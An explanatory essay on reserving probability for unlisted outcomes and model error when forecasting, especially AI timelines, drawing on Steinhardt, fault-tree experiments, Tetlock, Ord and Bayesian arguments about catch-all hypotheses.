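# Leaving probability for "something else" when forecasting AI

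## What the reserve is and how to calculate it

A forecast usually starts from a list of possible outcomes, or from a model that turns assumptions into probabilities. The list may be incomplete and the model may be wrong, so many forecasters keep a reserve, which is probability held outside the list or the model for "something else". AI timelines are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability or impact. The reserve matters for them because a timeline often rests on a single model of something that has never happened before. The right size for a reserve depends on the question, and can be as little as 1% or as much as 70%.

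### Counting what the list leaves out

Jacob Steinhardt describes one of his own failed forecasts in *The "Other" Option*, a chapter from a forecasting course. He was predicting which NBA basketball player would average the most points per game between 20 and 27 October 2021. He thought of five stars and gave them 19%, 17%, 16%, 13% and 12%, which left 23% for everyone else. Ja Morant won, and neither he nor the runner-up was among the five. Steinhardt later concluded that he should have given "other" 60–70%.

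Things with a 23% chance happen about one time in four, so one miss does not show that 23% was too low. Steinhardt could have made a better argument beforehand by counting players. The league has 30 teams, so 30 players are the best on their team, and the list covered five of them. If each of the other 25 had half the chance of LeBron James, the last of the five at 12%, they would have 6% each and 150% in total, against 77% for the named players. Scaling the combined 227% down to 100% gives the other 25 players 66%.

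A more detailed version sorts all 450 players into tiers and weights each tier, using weights that Steinhardt admits to making up. Each of the five stars counts as 1 and each of the other 25 best players as a third, for a total of 13.3, so the stars hold 37.5%. The 30 second-best players are each a quarter as likely to win as the average best player, so they add a quarter to the total and cut the stars' share to 30%. The remaining 390 players add little, and might lift "other" from 70% to 74%. The calculation ignores how one player's score depends on another's, but no plausible change to the weights brings the answer back to 23%.

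Steinhardt then checked the estimate against the first 18 weeks of the 2020–21 season. Steph Curry, the season's top scorer, led in five of those weeks, the second-ranked player in four and the third-ranked in one. In the other eight, the leader came from outside the season's top six. Even a list of those six, chosen from the final standings, would therefore have missed the weekly leader 44% of the time. Someone forecasting a new season knows less, which is why Steinhardt regards 44% as consistent with 60–70%. Eighteen weeks is a small sample, so the check is better evidence for a large reserve than for any exact figure.

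So many players can win because weekly scores vary by much more than the winning margin. In three successive weeks of January 2021, the leader won by 12, 2 and 1 points, while a top scorer's weekly total had a standard deviation of about 30. Over three or four games, that much variation puts about 17 to 25 players within reach of first place.

For the weekend of 13 November 2021, by contrast, Steinhardt found about ten films that could conceivably top the US box office. Forecasters on a discussion board expected *Eternals* to take about $25 million, *Clifford* $12 million, *Dune* $5 million and every other film less. Steinhardt could hardly imagine those figures being wrong by more than a factor of five, so he thought all the films outside the top three might deserve as little as a 1% chance between them. He had not looked up how often such forecasts miss by that much, and he would have added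 a little probability in case he had misread the list.

### Missing outcomes, wrong models and ill-fitting questions

That last allowance does not depend on how many films are showing, because a model can be wrong even when the list of outcomes is complete. For example, "AI reaches this level by 2035" and "AI does not reach this level by 2035" cover every case, but a model that puts 60% on the first may misdescribe how AI develops. The question's terms may also not fit what happens. Morant's win was a different problem, because that outcome was missing from the list and a longer list would have fixed it.

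Misha Yagudin, a highly ranked forecaster whose comments appear in Steinhardt's chapter, gives an example of a question whose terms fit the outcome poorly. In 2020 forecasters had to say whether Saudi Arabia would cancel the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, because of the coronavirus. The wording suggested two outcomes, a cancelled Hajj or a normal one. Yagudin's team asked whether the Saudi government had other options, and found several that would suit everyone involved better. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported in *Saudi Arabia to hold ‘very limited’ hajj because of coronavirus* that in late June the government admitted only "very limited numbers" of people already living in the country to an event that normally draws about two million. Kersten (2020), in *Covid-19 and Pilgrimage*, observed that the government had technically not cancelled the Hajj but had effectively done so.

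Whether that counts as a yes or a no depends on the question's rules. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran a question of this kind, *Before 28 July 2020, will Saudi Arabia announce the cancellation or suspension* (2020). Its rules said that restrictions without a cancellation or suspension would not count, and it closed as "No". The crowd of 264 forecasters had come to favour "No" only on 18 June, four days before the announcement. Under those rules, a forecaster who thought of a restricted Hajj did not need an "other" category, because all of that probability belonged under "No". Steinhardt (2025), in slides also titled *The “Other” Option*, lists more yes-or-no questions that can hide further options, including whether Ukraine would cede the Donbas to Russia by January 2026.

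Sometimes a question's rules don't cover what happens. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, with a silver medal for a program that could pass as human before a panel of judges. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked for a date, and the handful of people who answered gave a median of July 2031. But the contest had last run in 2019, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, and the site eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so no date could have been right. The same defunct contest supplied one of the four criteria in a far more prominent Metaculus question, on the arrival of the first "weakly general" AI. The remedy for this kind of fault is to read the rules and ask how they would apply to awkward cases, since better arithmetic does not help.

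### The catch-all hypothesis

In philosophy of science, the catch-all hypothesis is the hypothesis that none of the listed explanations or outcomes is true. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, credits the term to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the idea in a 1970 essay, "Scientific Inference". Salmon's example is nineteenth-century optics. Physicists were choosing between particle and wave theories of light, and could not be sure that either was true. To apply Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities using evidence, they needed a third hypothesis, that both were false.

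Shimony's wider aim was open-mindedness. The central principle of the 1970 essay, as Shimony later restated it in *Vindication*, was that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of winning. If the probabilities of the theories already listed add up to 100%, a theory that nobody has yet proposed starts with zero. According to *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), Shimony nonetheless advised against putting a number on the catch-all. Steinhardt's "23% other" therefore goes further than Shimony, who originated the idea, was willing to go.

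An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows how a closed list can mislead. A food inspector assumes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella, and each dish from a careless kitchen a 20% chance. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. On her assumptions, a careless kitchen would produce that result about once in 3,000 visits and a careful one about once in ten billion. If she started with even odds between the two, Bayes's theorem now gives odds of more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips themselves may be contaminated. If she had initially given contaminated strips a probability of 1% and split the rest evenly between the two kitchens, the five positives would have raised that 1% to about 98%. She can do this calculation only because she has thought of the strips and can estimate how likely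 five positives would be if they were contaminated. She couldn't make that estimate for an unspecified "something else".

A reserve that evidence cannot reduce also limits confidence in every listed theory. Suppose evidence rules out all the listed theories but one and leaves the catch-all untouched. The surviving theory's new probability is its original probability divided by the sum of that probability and the catch-all's. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* concludes that if the catch-all started level with the best theory, the best theory can never rise above one half. The catch-all loses probability when someone names one of the possibilities it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can now list as a possible cause of a patient's symptoms instead of leaving it under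 "something else". On the simplest account, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off", the new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all and the older hypotheses keep theirs.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a model has the right structure, and parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into it. Lord Kelvin, for example, used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The width of that range reflected parameter uncertainty. Trying more values for the inputs would not have fixed the estimate, because the model left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth, which nobody then knew about. The accepted age today is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times Kelvin's upper figure.

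In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use Kelvin's case. They find the usual two categories too crude, and divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Kelvin's failure was in his theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation failure, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

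Whatever the source of the error, the same formula covers it. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A model or report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound, and how likely the event is if it is not. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. They do not think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is harsh. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and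 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do, and most errors never lead to a retraction.

A flawed estimate of one in a billion is more likely to be too low than too high, because almost any replacement would be higher. Similarly, doubt about a near-certainty lowers the estimate. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) gives the more general rule that doubt about an argument moves a forecaster towards whatever they would have believed without it. If an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion, and the forecaster would otherwise have said 50%, distrust of the model moves the forecast towards 50%. In a fair-looking lottery with a billion tickets, distrust doesn't change the estimate of a ticket's chance of winning. The draw may be rigged, but nobody has reason to think it is rigged for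 one ticket-holder in particular, so the fallback estimate is still one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some critics feared could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had responded with a careful safety analysis made up of three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second term of the formula must stay below about 1.5 in ten million to keep expected deaths under 1,000, a purely illustrative limit. Even if only one such analysis in 10,000 contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must then be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues found no argument for a figure that low and called for more work before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

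The safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, contained a real flaw. The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held even though the original argument was unsound. This supports taking errors seriously without assuming that an error means danger. The overall estimate depends mostly on P(X|not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate.

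They also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when the chance of a flawed argument is around one in a thousand. Few people would give a model of AI progress so low a chance of being wrong, and if that chance is in the tens of per cent, the second term matters at every level of probability.

### Spreading the doubt over dates

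In a hypothetical case, a model gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some level within ten years. The forecaster is 80% confident in the model and would have said 30% without it. That 30% might come from an outside view, which is an estimate based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way. The forecast is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

The forecast is 60% times 80%, plus the fallback estimate times the remaining 20%, so it can range from 48% to 68%. Doubt about the model lowers the forecast if the fallback is below 60% and raises it if the fallback is above 60%. A common mistake is to leave out the fallback and stop at 48%, which assumes that AI won't arrive within ten years if the model is wrong. The model may be wrong because AI arrives sooner than it predicts.

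A timeline covers many dates, so the fallback must also be a distribution over dates. The table extends the example with two possible fallbacks, each given a weight of 20%.

| When AI reaches the level | Model | Fallback 1 | Forecast with fallback 1 | Fallback 2 | Forecast with fallback 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 30% | 10% | 26% | 40% | 32% |
| 5 to 10 years | 30% | 20% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
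| 10 to 25 years | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Later or never | 10% | 40% | 16% | 40% | 16% |

Fallback 1 moves the forecast later. If probability is spread evenly within each period, the median rises from a little over eight years to a little over nine. Fallback 2 reflects the view that, if the model is wrong, AI will probably come either very soon or much later. It adds probability at both ends but barely changes the median. Both fallbacks reflect the same distrust of the model, so readers of a published timeline that reports only "20% model uncertainty" could not tell which one was used.

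## The case for a reserve: people underrate what is not listed

The main argument for deliberately keeping a reserve is that people otherwise leave too little probability for whatever they failed to list. Steinhardt's 23% for "other" in the basketball forecast is one example. Psychologists have produced the same error in experiments by hiding part of a list and measuring how much probability people gave to "other".

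### Causes missing from a list

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the original experiment in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways a complex system can fail, which engineers use to estimate how often it will fail. The full tree in the experiment was for a car that won't start, and had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". The psychologists asked college students how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, and warned them that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

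The 93 students who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8%. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category should have gained their whole share. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that it did not, and includes results for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

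| Who saw the short tree | Branches missing | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students should have moved 39 percentage points to "all other problems" but moved only about six. They gave the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still on the tree. The second group moved 15 of the 53 points it should have moved, and ended up almost exactly where Steinhardt did. In a further study, people who saw a short tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall.

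The "should have been" column comes from the answers of other people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people give the same causes less weight when nobody names them, but not how large the category should be, since the full tree may have had gaps too.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were, but their figures show a little more sensitivity than that. The mechanics moved about 15 points out of 38, a much larger share than the students who saw the same short tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison, and the mechanics who saw the short tree still gave "all other problems" only half the probability it should have had. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment with managers and found the same kind of underestimate.

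*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people underestimate "other" on a fault tree mainly because of availability, the tendency to judge things more likely when examples come easily to mind. It also tested two explanations that could make a low figure sensible. People may trust that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so anything missing is probably minor. Or they may count a missing cause under a branch that remains, for example by treating an ignition fault as battery trouble. The study varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and looked separately at which causes people could think of and how they sorted them into branches. Unclear categories made the underestimate worse, but trust in the tree did not contribute to it, even though the participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

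That result matters for forecasters who write their own lists, because they have just as much difficulty thinking of what is missing. If misplaced trust in a list's designer had explained the error, the experiments would have been of little use to them, since they have no designer to defer to.

### When experts rule things out

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics over almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and that more than a quarter of their sure things did not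 happen. A review of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the second figure at about 27% and counts 284 experts and 82,361 predictions.

On a question like the one about growth, the three answers covered every case, so an "other" category would not have caught errors. The experts were too sure of their own account of how the world works, which is evidence for reserving some probability for the chance that one's model is wrong. Jason Collins, in his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that few of the experts did this without prompting. When giving odds, they almost always assumed that their own interpretation was right.

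In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock described someone who leaves some probability for outcomes outside a forecast. This person is 72% confident that the UN climate panel's temperature projections for 2100 are right to within 0.3°C. Tetlock split the remaining 28% evenly between warming above and below that range. He meant the numbers only as an illustration and said he had not done the reading needed to defend them.

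Engineers have made the same mistake with physical systems. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the five as independent would have put the chance of losing all of them at one in ten billion. Estimating the 1% more carefully would not have revealed the problem. Slovic and colleagues also describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it.

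Tetlock's 15% depends on the questions he asked, and he chose hard ones, so it is not a general rate at which things experts call impossible happen. Collins repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's criticism that no question offered an absurd answer, such as growth of a million per cent. With a few such answers included, the experts would have correctly ruled out many more outcomes. Tetlock and his co-authors later wrote in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The finding applies best to outcomes that someone thought worth asking about and an expert then dismissed.

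*Superforecasting* advises forecasters to start with the outside view, adjust it for the details of the case, and then combine the result with other people's views. The outside view helps because a record of past cases includes failures from causes nobody foresaw. For example, about one new dam in 300 had failed when its reservoir was first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues in 1980, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain that they had solved the problems found during construction. An engineer who could think of no remaining fault could still have started from one in 300. This method only works where there is a record of similar cases.

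Combining perspectives helps because people's models fail in different ways. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes forecast better. In Collins's review, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors partly cancelled out, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of foxes.

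Tetlock's later work complicates the advice to keep a reserve. In a class published by Edge (2015), he credited his team's success in forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence agencies to good recruits, teamwork, training and an "extremizing algorithm", which averaged many forecasts and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. That is the opposite of adding a reserve. The usual reason for extremizing is that each forecaster is cautious because they lack information that others in the group have, so the average is more cautious than the group's combined knowledge warrants. This reason doesn't apply to a person working alone from one model.

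### Two estimates for unlisted dangers

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey on AI risk to 135 researchers and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe that different choices about AI could have avoided. An existential catastrophe meant one that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Respondents then divided the probability among five named scenarios and "other scenarios". The median answer was 20% for "other scenarios" and between 10% and 12.5% for each named one. The means were 25% and 15–18%.

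So these respondents, unlike the students, did not neglect the last line of the form. But in their comments, some described particular scenarios that the survey had left out, most of which nobody had written up in public. At least part of the 20% was therefore for possibilities the respondents already knew about, which makes it a poor measure of what nobody had thought of. The question's wording may also have raised the figure. Read literally, the question covered a nuclear war that well-designed AI would have prevented, and the researchers agreed that they couldn't tell whether people had read it that way.

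The answers also varied widely. At least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario on the list, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one named scenario. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. If the researchers shared the students' bias, 20% was too low, but we can't check this because there is no full list of AI catastrophes.

Toby Ord, who had co-written the analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, gave a separate estimate for unforeseen dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). A table in the book lists the chance, in his view, that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Ord gave about one in ten to AI that is not aligned with human values and one in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. He gave one in 30 to "unforeseen" risks of human origin, which is about a third of the figure for AI and 33 times the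 figure for nuclear war. Known but less studied dangers, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, are on their own line at one in 50. Separating the two makes the reserve easier to interpret, because readers can see how much of it is for dangers Ord could name.

Ord warned that any figure in the table could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks between about 1% and 10%. Both his estimate and the survey predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They show how researchers have handled the unlisted part of a risk, but should not serve as current estimates of it.

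### Imagining more possibilities

If people underrate causes that don't come to mind, the natural remedy is to have them think of more causes. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found in their 1988 study that this helped. Businesses pay consultants for a more elaborate version, in which managers write detailed stories about several different futures to reduce their overconfidence. When Tetlock tested this method on political experts, it made their forecasts worse.

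The experts considered whether Canada would break up, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, and the future of the Japanese economy. On Canada, their probabilities for the basic question correctly added up to 100%. Tetlock then split the outcomes into more specific scenarios, combining different election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of ill feeling between the two sides. The experts gave each scenario a probability, and Collins reports that the total rose to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. In *Mind Wide Open*, Caplan adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected, and that the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that did not happen. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios without considering them.

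Canada stayed together, so any method that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to look inaccurate. With only two topics, that part of the result could be bad luck. But probabilities that total 158% are a mistake whatever happened, because they should total 100%.

Scaling the numbers back down to total 100% does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays united. She then reads several vivid stories about a break-up and gives them a combined 60%, while giving the duller stories in which Canada survives 98%. Dividing by the total of 158% puts the chance of a break-up at 38%, nearly double her original figure, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. When Tetlock's foxes adjusted their numbers in this way, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

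Both results fit the explanation that people give too much weight to the possibilities they are shown. In the fault-tree experiments, some causes were missing and the answers had to add up to 100, so thinking of another cause could only take points away from the listed branches, which already had too many. Tetlock's scenarios were more detailed versions of outcomes already on the list, and the experts judged them one at a time without a fixed total. Each new scenario made its outcome seem more likely.

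Slovic and colleagues had found a smaller version of this effect in the car experiment. When they divided one branch into two, people blamed the same set of problems for about 30% more failures. Adding detail within a branch made little difference, so the effect came from the number of separate headings. The researchers also imagined an engineer trying to reassure the public about buried nuclear waste by describing every unlikely way it could escape. The audience might well go home more worried, having never realised that so much could go wrong.

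Forecasters can write scenarios about AI to look for outcomes missing from their list, but they should set the probabilities of the broad outcomes first. The probability of each detailed scenario then has to come out of the probability of the broad outcome it belongs to. If a scenario describes something new, its probability should normally come out of the reserve, as in Earman's "shaving off". It also helps to describe the outcomes on each side of a question in similar detail, since five stories in which AI arrives early and one in which it arrives late will tilt the forecast towards early arrival.

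Tetlock's later tournaments included training along these lines. Some forecasters learned to develop scenarios. *Better forecasting* mentions that their course taught them to consider best and worst cases and to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Others took a course in probability instead. The training took less than an hour a year, and it is one of the few attempts to train people out of their biases that have improved their judgement.

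## The case against a separate number: it predicts nothing and can cost accuracy

Someone can accept that most lists are too short and still object to adding "something else: 20%". Nobody knows what evidence to expect if "something else" is true, so nobody can tell whether new evidence should raise or lower the 20%. Including it also lowers the probabilities of the listed outcomes, so a forecaster whose list was complete scores worse than they would have without it.

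### Evidence cannot test "something else"

The blog post *G.A. Barnard* reprints part of a 1962 book in which the statistician George Barnard challenged Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics. Barnard argued that probabilities have to add up to 100%, which requires a list of every hypothesis that might explain the data, and that nobody can write such a list. Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else" to it. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. That question has no answer because "something else" doesn't describe any particular penny.

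Bayes's theorem requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, including "something else". The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The theorem multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, then scales the results to total 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives hypothesis A 50%, hypothesis B 30% and "something else" 20%. New evidence arrives that had a 10% chance of appearing if A is true and a 20% chance if B is true. Multiplying gives 5 for A and 6 for B, so the odds move from 5:3 in favour of A to 6:5 in favour of B, whatever "something else" turns out to be. But the probabilities of A and B also depend on the likelihood of the evidence under "something else", which the forecaster has to invent.

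| Assumed chance of the evidence under "something else" | A | B | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 10% | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 50% | 24% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 16% | 19% | 65% |

B started at 30%. The same evidence raises it to 55% in the top row and lowers it to 19% in the bottom row, so the forecaster can't tell whether the evidence supports B.

Savage admitted that this likelihood would be "particularly vague", but thought the method would work as long as one honestly believed that "something else" was "rather improbable". For example, if the forecaster had kept only 1% for "something else" and split the rest between A and B in the same proportions, B would end up between 51% and 55% whatever the missing likelihood was. But Steinhardt's 60–70% for unlisted basketball players is far from improbable, and even a small reserve can become important if the evidence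 is very unlikely under every listed hypothesis, as when the probability that the food inspector's test strips were contaminated rose from 1% to about 98%.

Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the discussion, thought Barnard's point was a distraction. He said that a probability calculated from a list assumes the truth is on the list, and that if someone proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Lindley called the probability of everything unlisted ε, the letter mathematicians use for very small quantities. Barnard replied that this probability could be anything up to 1 and added: "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Barnard also argued that probabilities calculated from different lists may not be comparable. If a statistician concludes that each of two pennies has a one in three chance of being fair, but considered different alternatives for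 each, the two figures rest on different assumptions. Another participant, E. S. Pearson, suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

The objection is weaker when the forecaster knows what "other" contains. Steinhardt's "other" consisted of real basketball players, and if one of them had scored 50 points in the first game of the week, he could have estimated how much that improved that player's chances. The objection also doesn't matter to someone who never revises their forecast. But forecasters do revise AI timelines as new results come in, and a reserve for unknown faults in a model gives them no way to account for those results. This is one reason some of them would rather improve the model than put a percentage on its faults.

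### Making room for a new theory

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept Barnard's point and build a method around it, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all hypothesis a probability, τ, but specify only that it lies between 0 and 1, and they leave the hypothesis's likelihood unspecified. Each listed theory gets the probability it would have had without a catch-all, multiplied by (1 − τ). The unknown quantities then cancel out of any comparison between two listed theories, which is why the forecaster above could calculate the odds between A and B.

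In this "vocal" version, the forecaster carries the unknowns through every calculation. In the "silent" version, the forecaster leaves out the catch-all and reports only probabilities that assume one of the listed theories is true. With A at 50 and B at 30, the reported probabilities are 62.5% and 37.5%. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when someone proposes a new theory.

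A new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, as in Earman's "shaving off". Suppose "something else" has 20 points and the forecaster decides that a newly named theory, C, deserves 12 of them, leaving 8. Wenmackers and Romeijn do not recommend putting a number on the catch-all, but their method allows it, and numbers make the rule easier to follow.

| | Before C | After C | After C, if a named theory is true |
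|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 54.3% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 32.6% |
| C | not yet named | 12% | 13.0% |
| Something else | 20% | 8% | left out |

In the last column, A and B are lower than their earlier 62.5% and 37.5%, but their ratio is still 5:3 because naming C is no reason to favour either one.

The 12% is what the forecaster would have given C before seeing any evidence, so the evidence already collected still has to be applied. If C made that evidence 80% likely, the scores are 5 for A, 6 for B and 9.6 for C, which makes C the best-supported theory. The remaining 8 points still have no likelihood, so C's probability could be anywhere from 34% to 47%. The possible range for A has narrowed from 16–45% before anyone named C to 17–24% now.

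A forecaster can therefore use evidence to decide when to look for a C, even without a likelihood for the catch-all. If the evidence was improbable under every listed theory, as five positive tests were for both kinds of kitchen, the list may be missing a theory.

The ratio between A and B stays fixed only if all of C's probability comes from "something else". If C turns out to be a variety of A, some of its probability should come from A, which changes the ratio. Wenmackers and Romeijn say they cover only one kind of theory change. They also accept that their method yields only conditional beliefs, a serious limitation for a forecaster who has to state the probability that AI reaches some level by 2035. Putting a number on the catch-all would remove that limitation but bring back a worry Earman raised. After 12 points go to C, only 8 are left, so later theories have to start with less and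 less probability, however good they are.

In standard Bayesian reasoning, someone whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will almost surely converge on it as evidence accumulates. De Heide (2021) proves in *Bayesian learning* that every version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, even after someone has named the true hypothesis. The guarantee fails because people could endlessly add theories tailored to the evidence already seen.

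For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and a friend then proposes that this exact sequence was bound to occur. The sequence had a probability of one in 1,024 if the coin is fair and 100% if the friend is right. Even if the friend's theory starts at 1% and the fair coin at 99%, the friend's theory ends up about ten times as likely as the fair coin. The next toss may refute it, but the friend can then propose another theory that fits all eleven tosses.

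De Heide's remedy is to give a new theory no credit for old evidence. The forecaster assigns that evidence the same probability under the new theory as they gave it at the time, so the theory can gain probability only from correct predictions about what comes next. The remedy also limits the starting probabilities of new theories. De Heide doubts that a catch-all of indefinite size can impose such a limit, so the remedy brings back the definite reserve that Wenmackers and Romeijn avoided.

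The remedy would leave the probability that the food inspector's strips are contaminated at 1% until she ran more tests, even though five positives out of five are good evidence of contamination. Contaminated strips are an ordinary fault that she could have listed before she started, whereas nobody could have picked out the exact sequence of coin tosses in advance. Before counting past results in favour of a new account of AI progress, a forecaster can likewise ask whether anyone could have listed that account without seeing those results.

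### What a reserve costs under the log score

The other objection is that a separate number can make a forecast less accurate. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score lower. Suppose a forecaster raises the reserve from 1% to 10% and shrinks the probabilities of the listed outcomes in proportion, from a total of 99% to 90%. The score falls by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, if a listed outcome happens, and rises by ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.30, if something unlisted happens.

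The larger reserve therefore improves the total score if lists fail more than about 4% of the time. In 100 questions with four failures, it lowers the score by about 9.15 across the 96 complete lists and raises it by about 9.21 across the four failures. The same calculation works for other reserve sizes.

| Reserve raised from 1% to | Cost if the list was complete | Gain if it was not | Pays if lists fail more than |
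|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 1.61 | 2.5% of the time |
| 10% | 0.10 | 2.30 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.21 | 3.00 | 6.6% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 3.91 | 14.9% |

The last column compares each reserve only with 1%. If lists fail 5% of the time, a 10% reserve scores better than 1%, but 5% scores better than either. On average, the log score is highest when the reserve equals the rate at which lists fail, so reserving more than that lowers the score. Reserving too little and reserving too much can lower it by different amounts. A forecaster who keeps 1% when lists fail 10% of the time loses about 0.14 per question compared with the best reserve, while one who keeps 10% when lists fail 1% of the time loses about 0.07.

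Reserving probability for "something else" can reduce accuracy, but this is an objection only to a reserve that is too large for the question. A 10% reserve would have been a poor choice for the November 2021 box office, where Steinhardt thought the unlisted films might deserve 1%, but far too small for the basketball question.

### What forecasting sites do with the remainder

The gain in the table also depends on the question having an outcome to which the forecaster can assign the reserve. The forecasting site's rules determine whether it does.

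Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on a yes-or-no question, so even a forecaster who feels certain must leave a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why users should be careful near those limits. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong.

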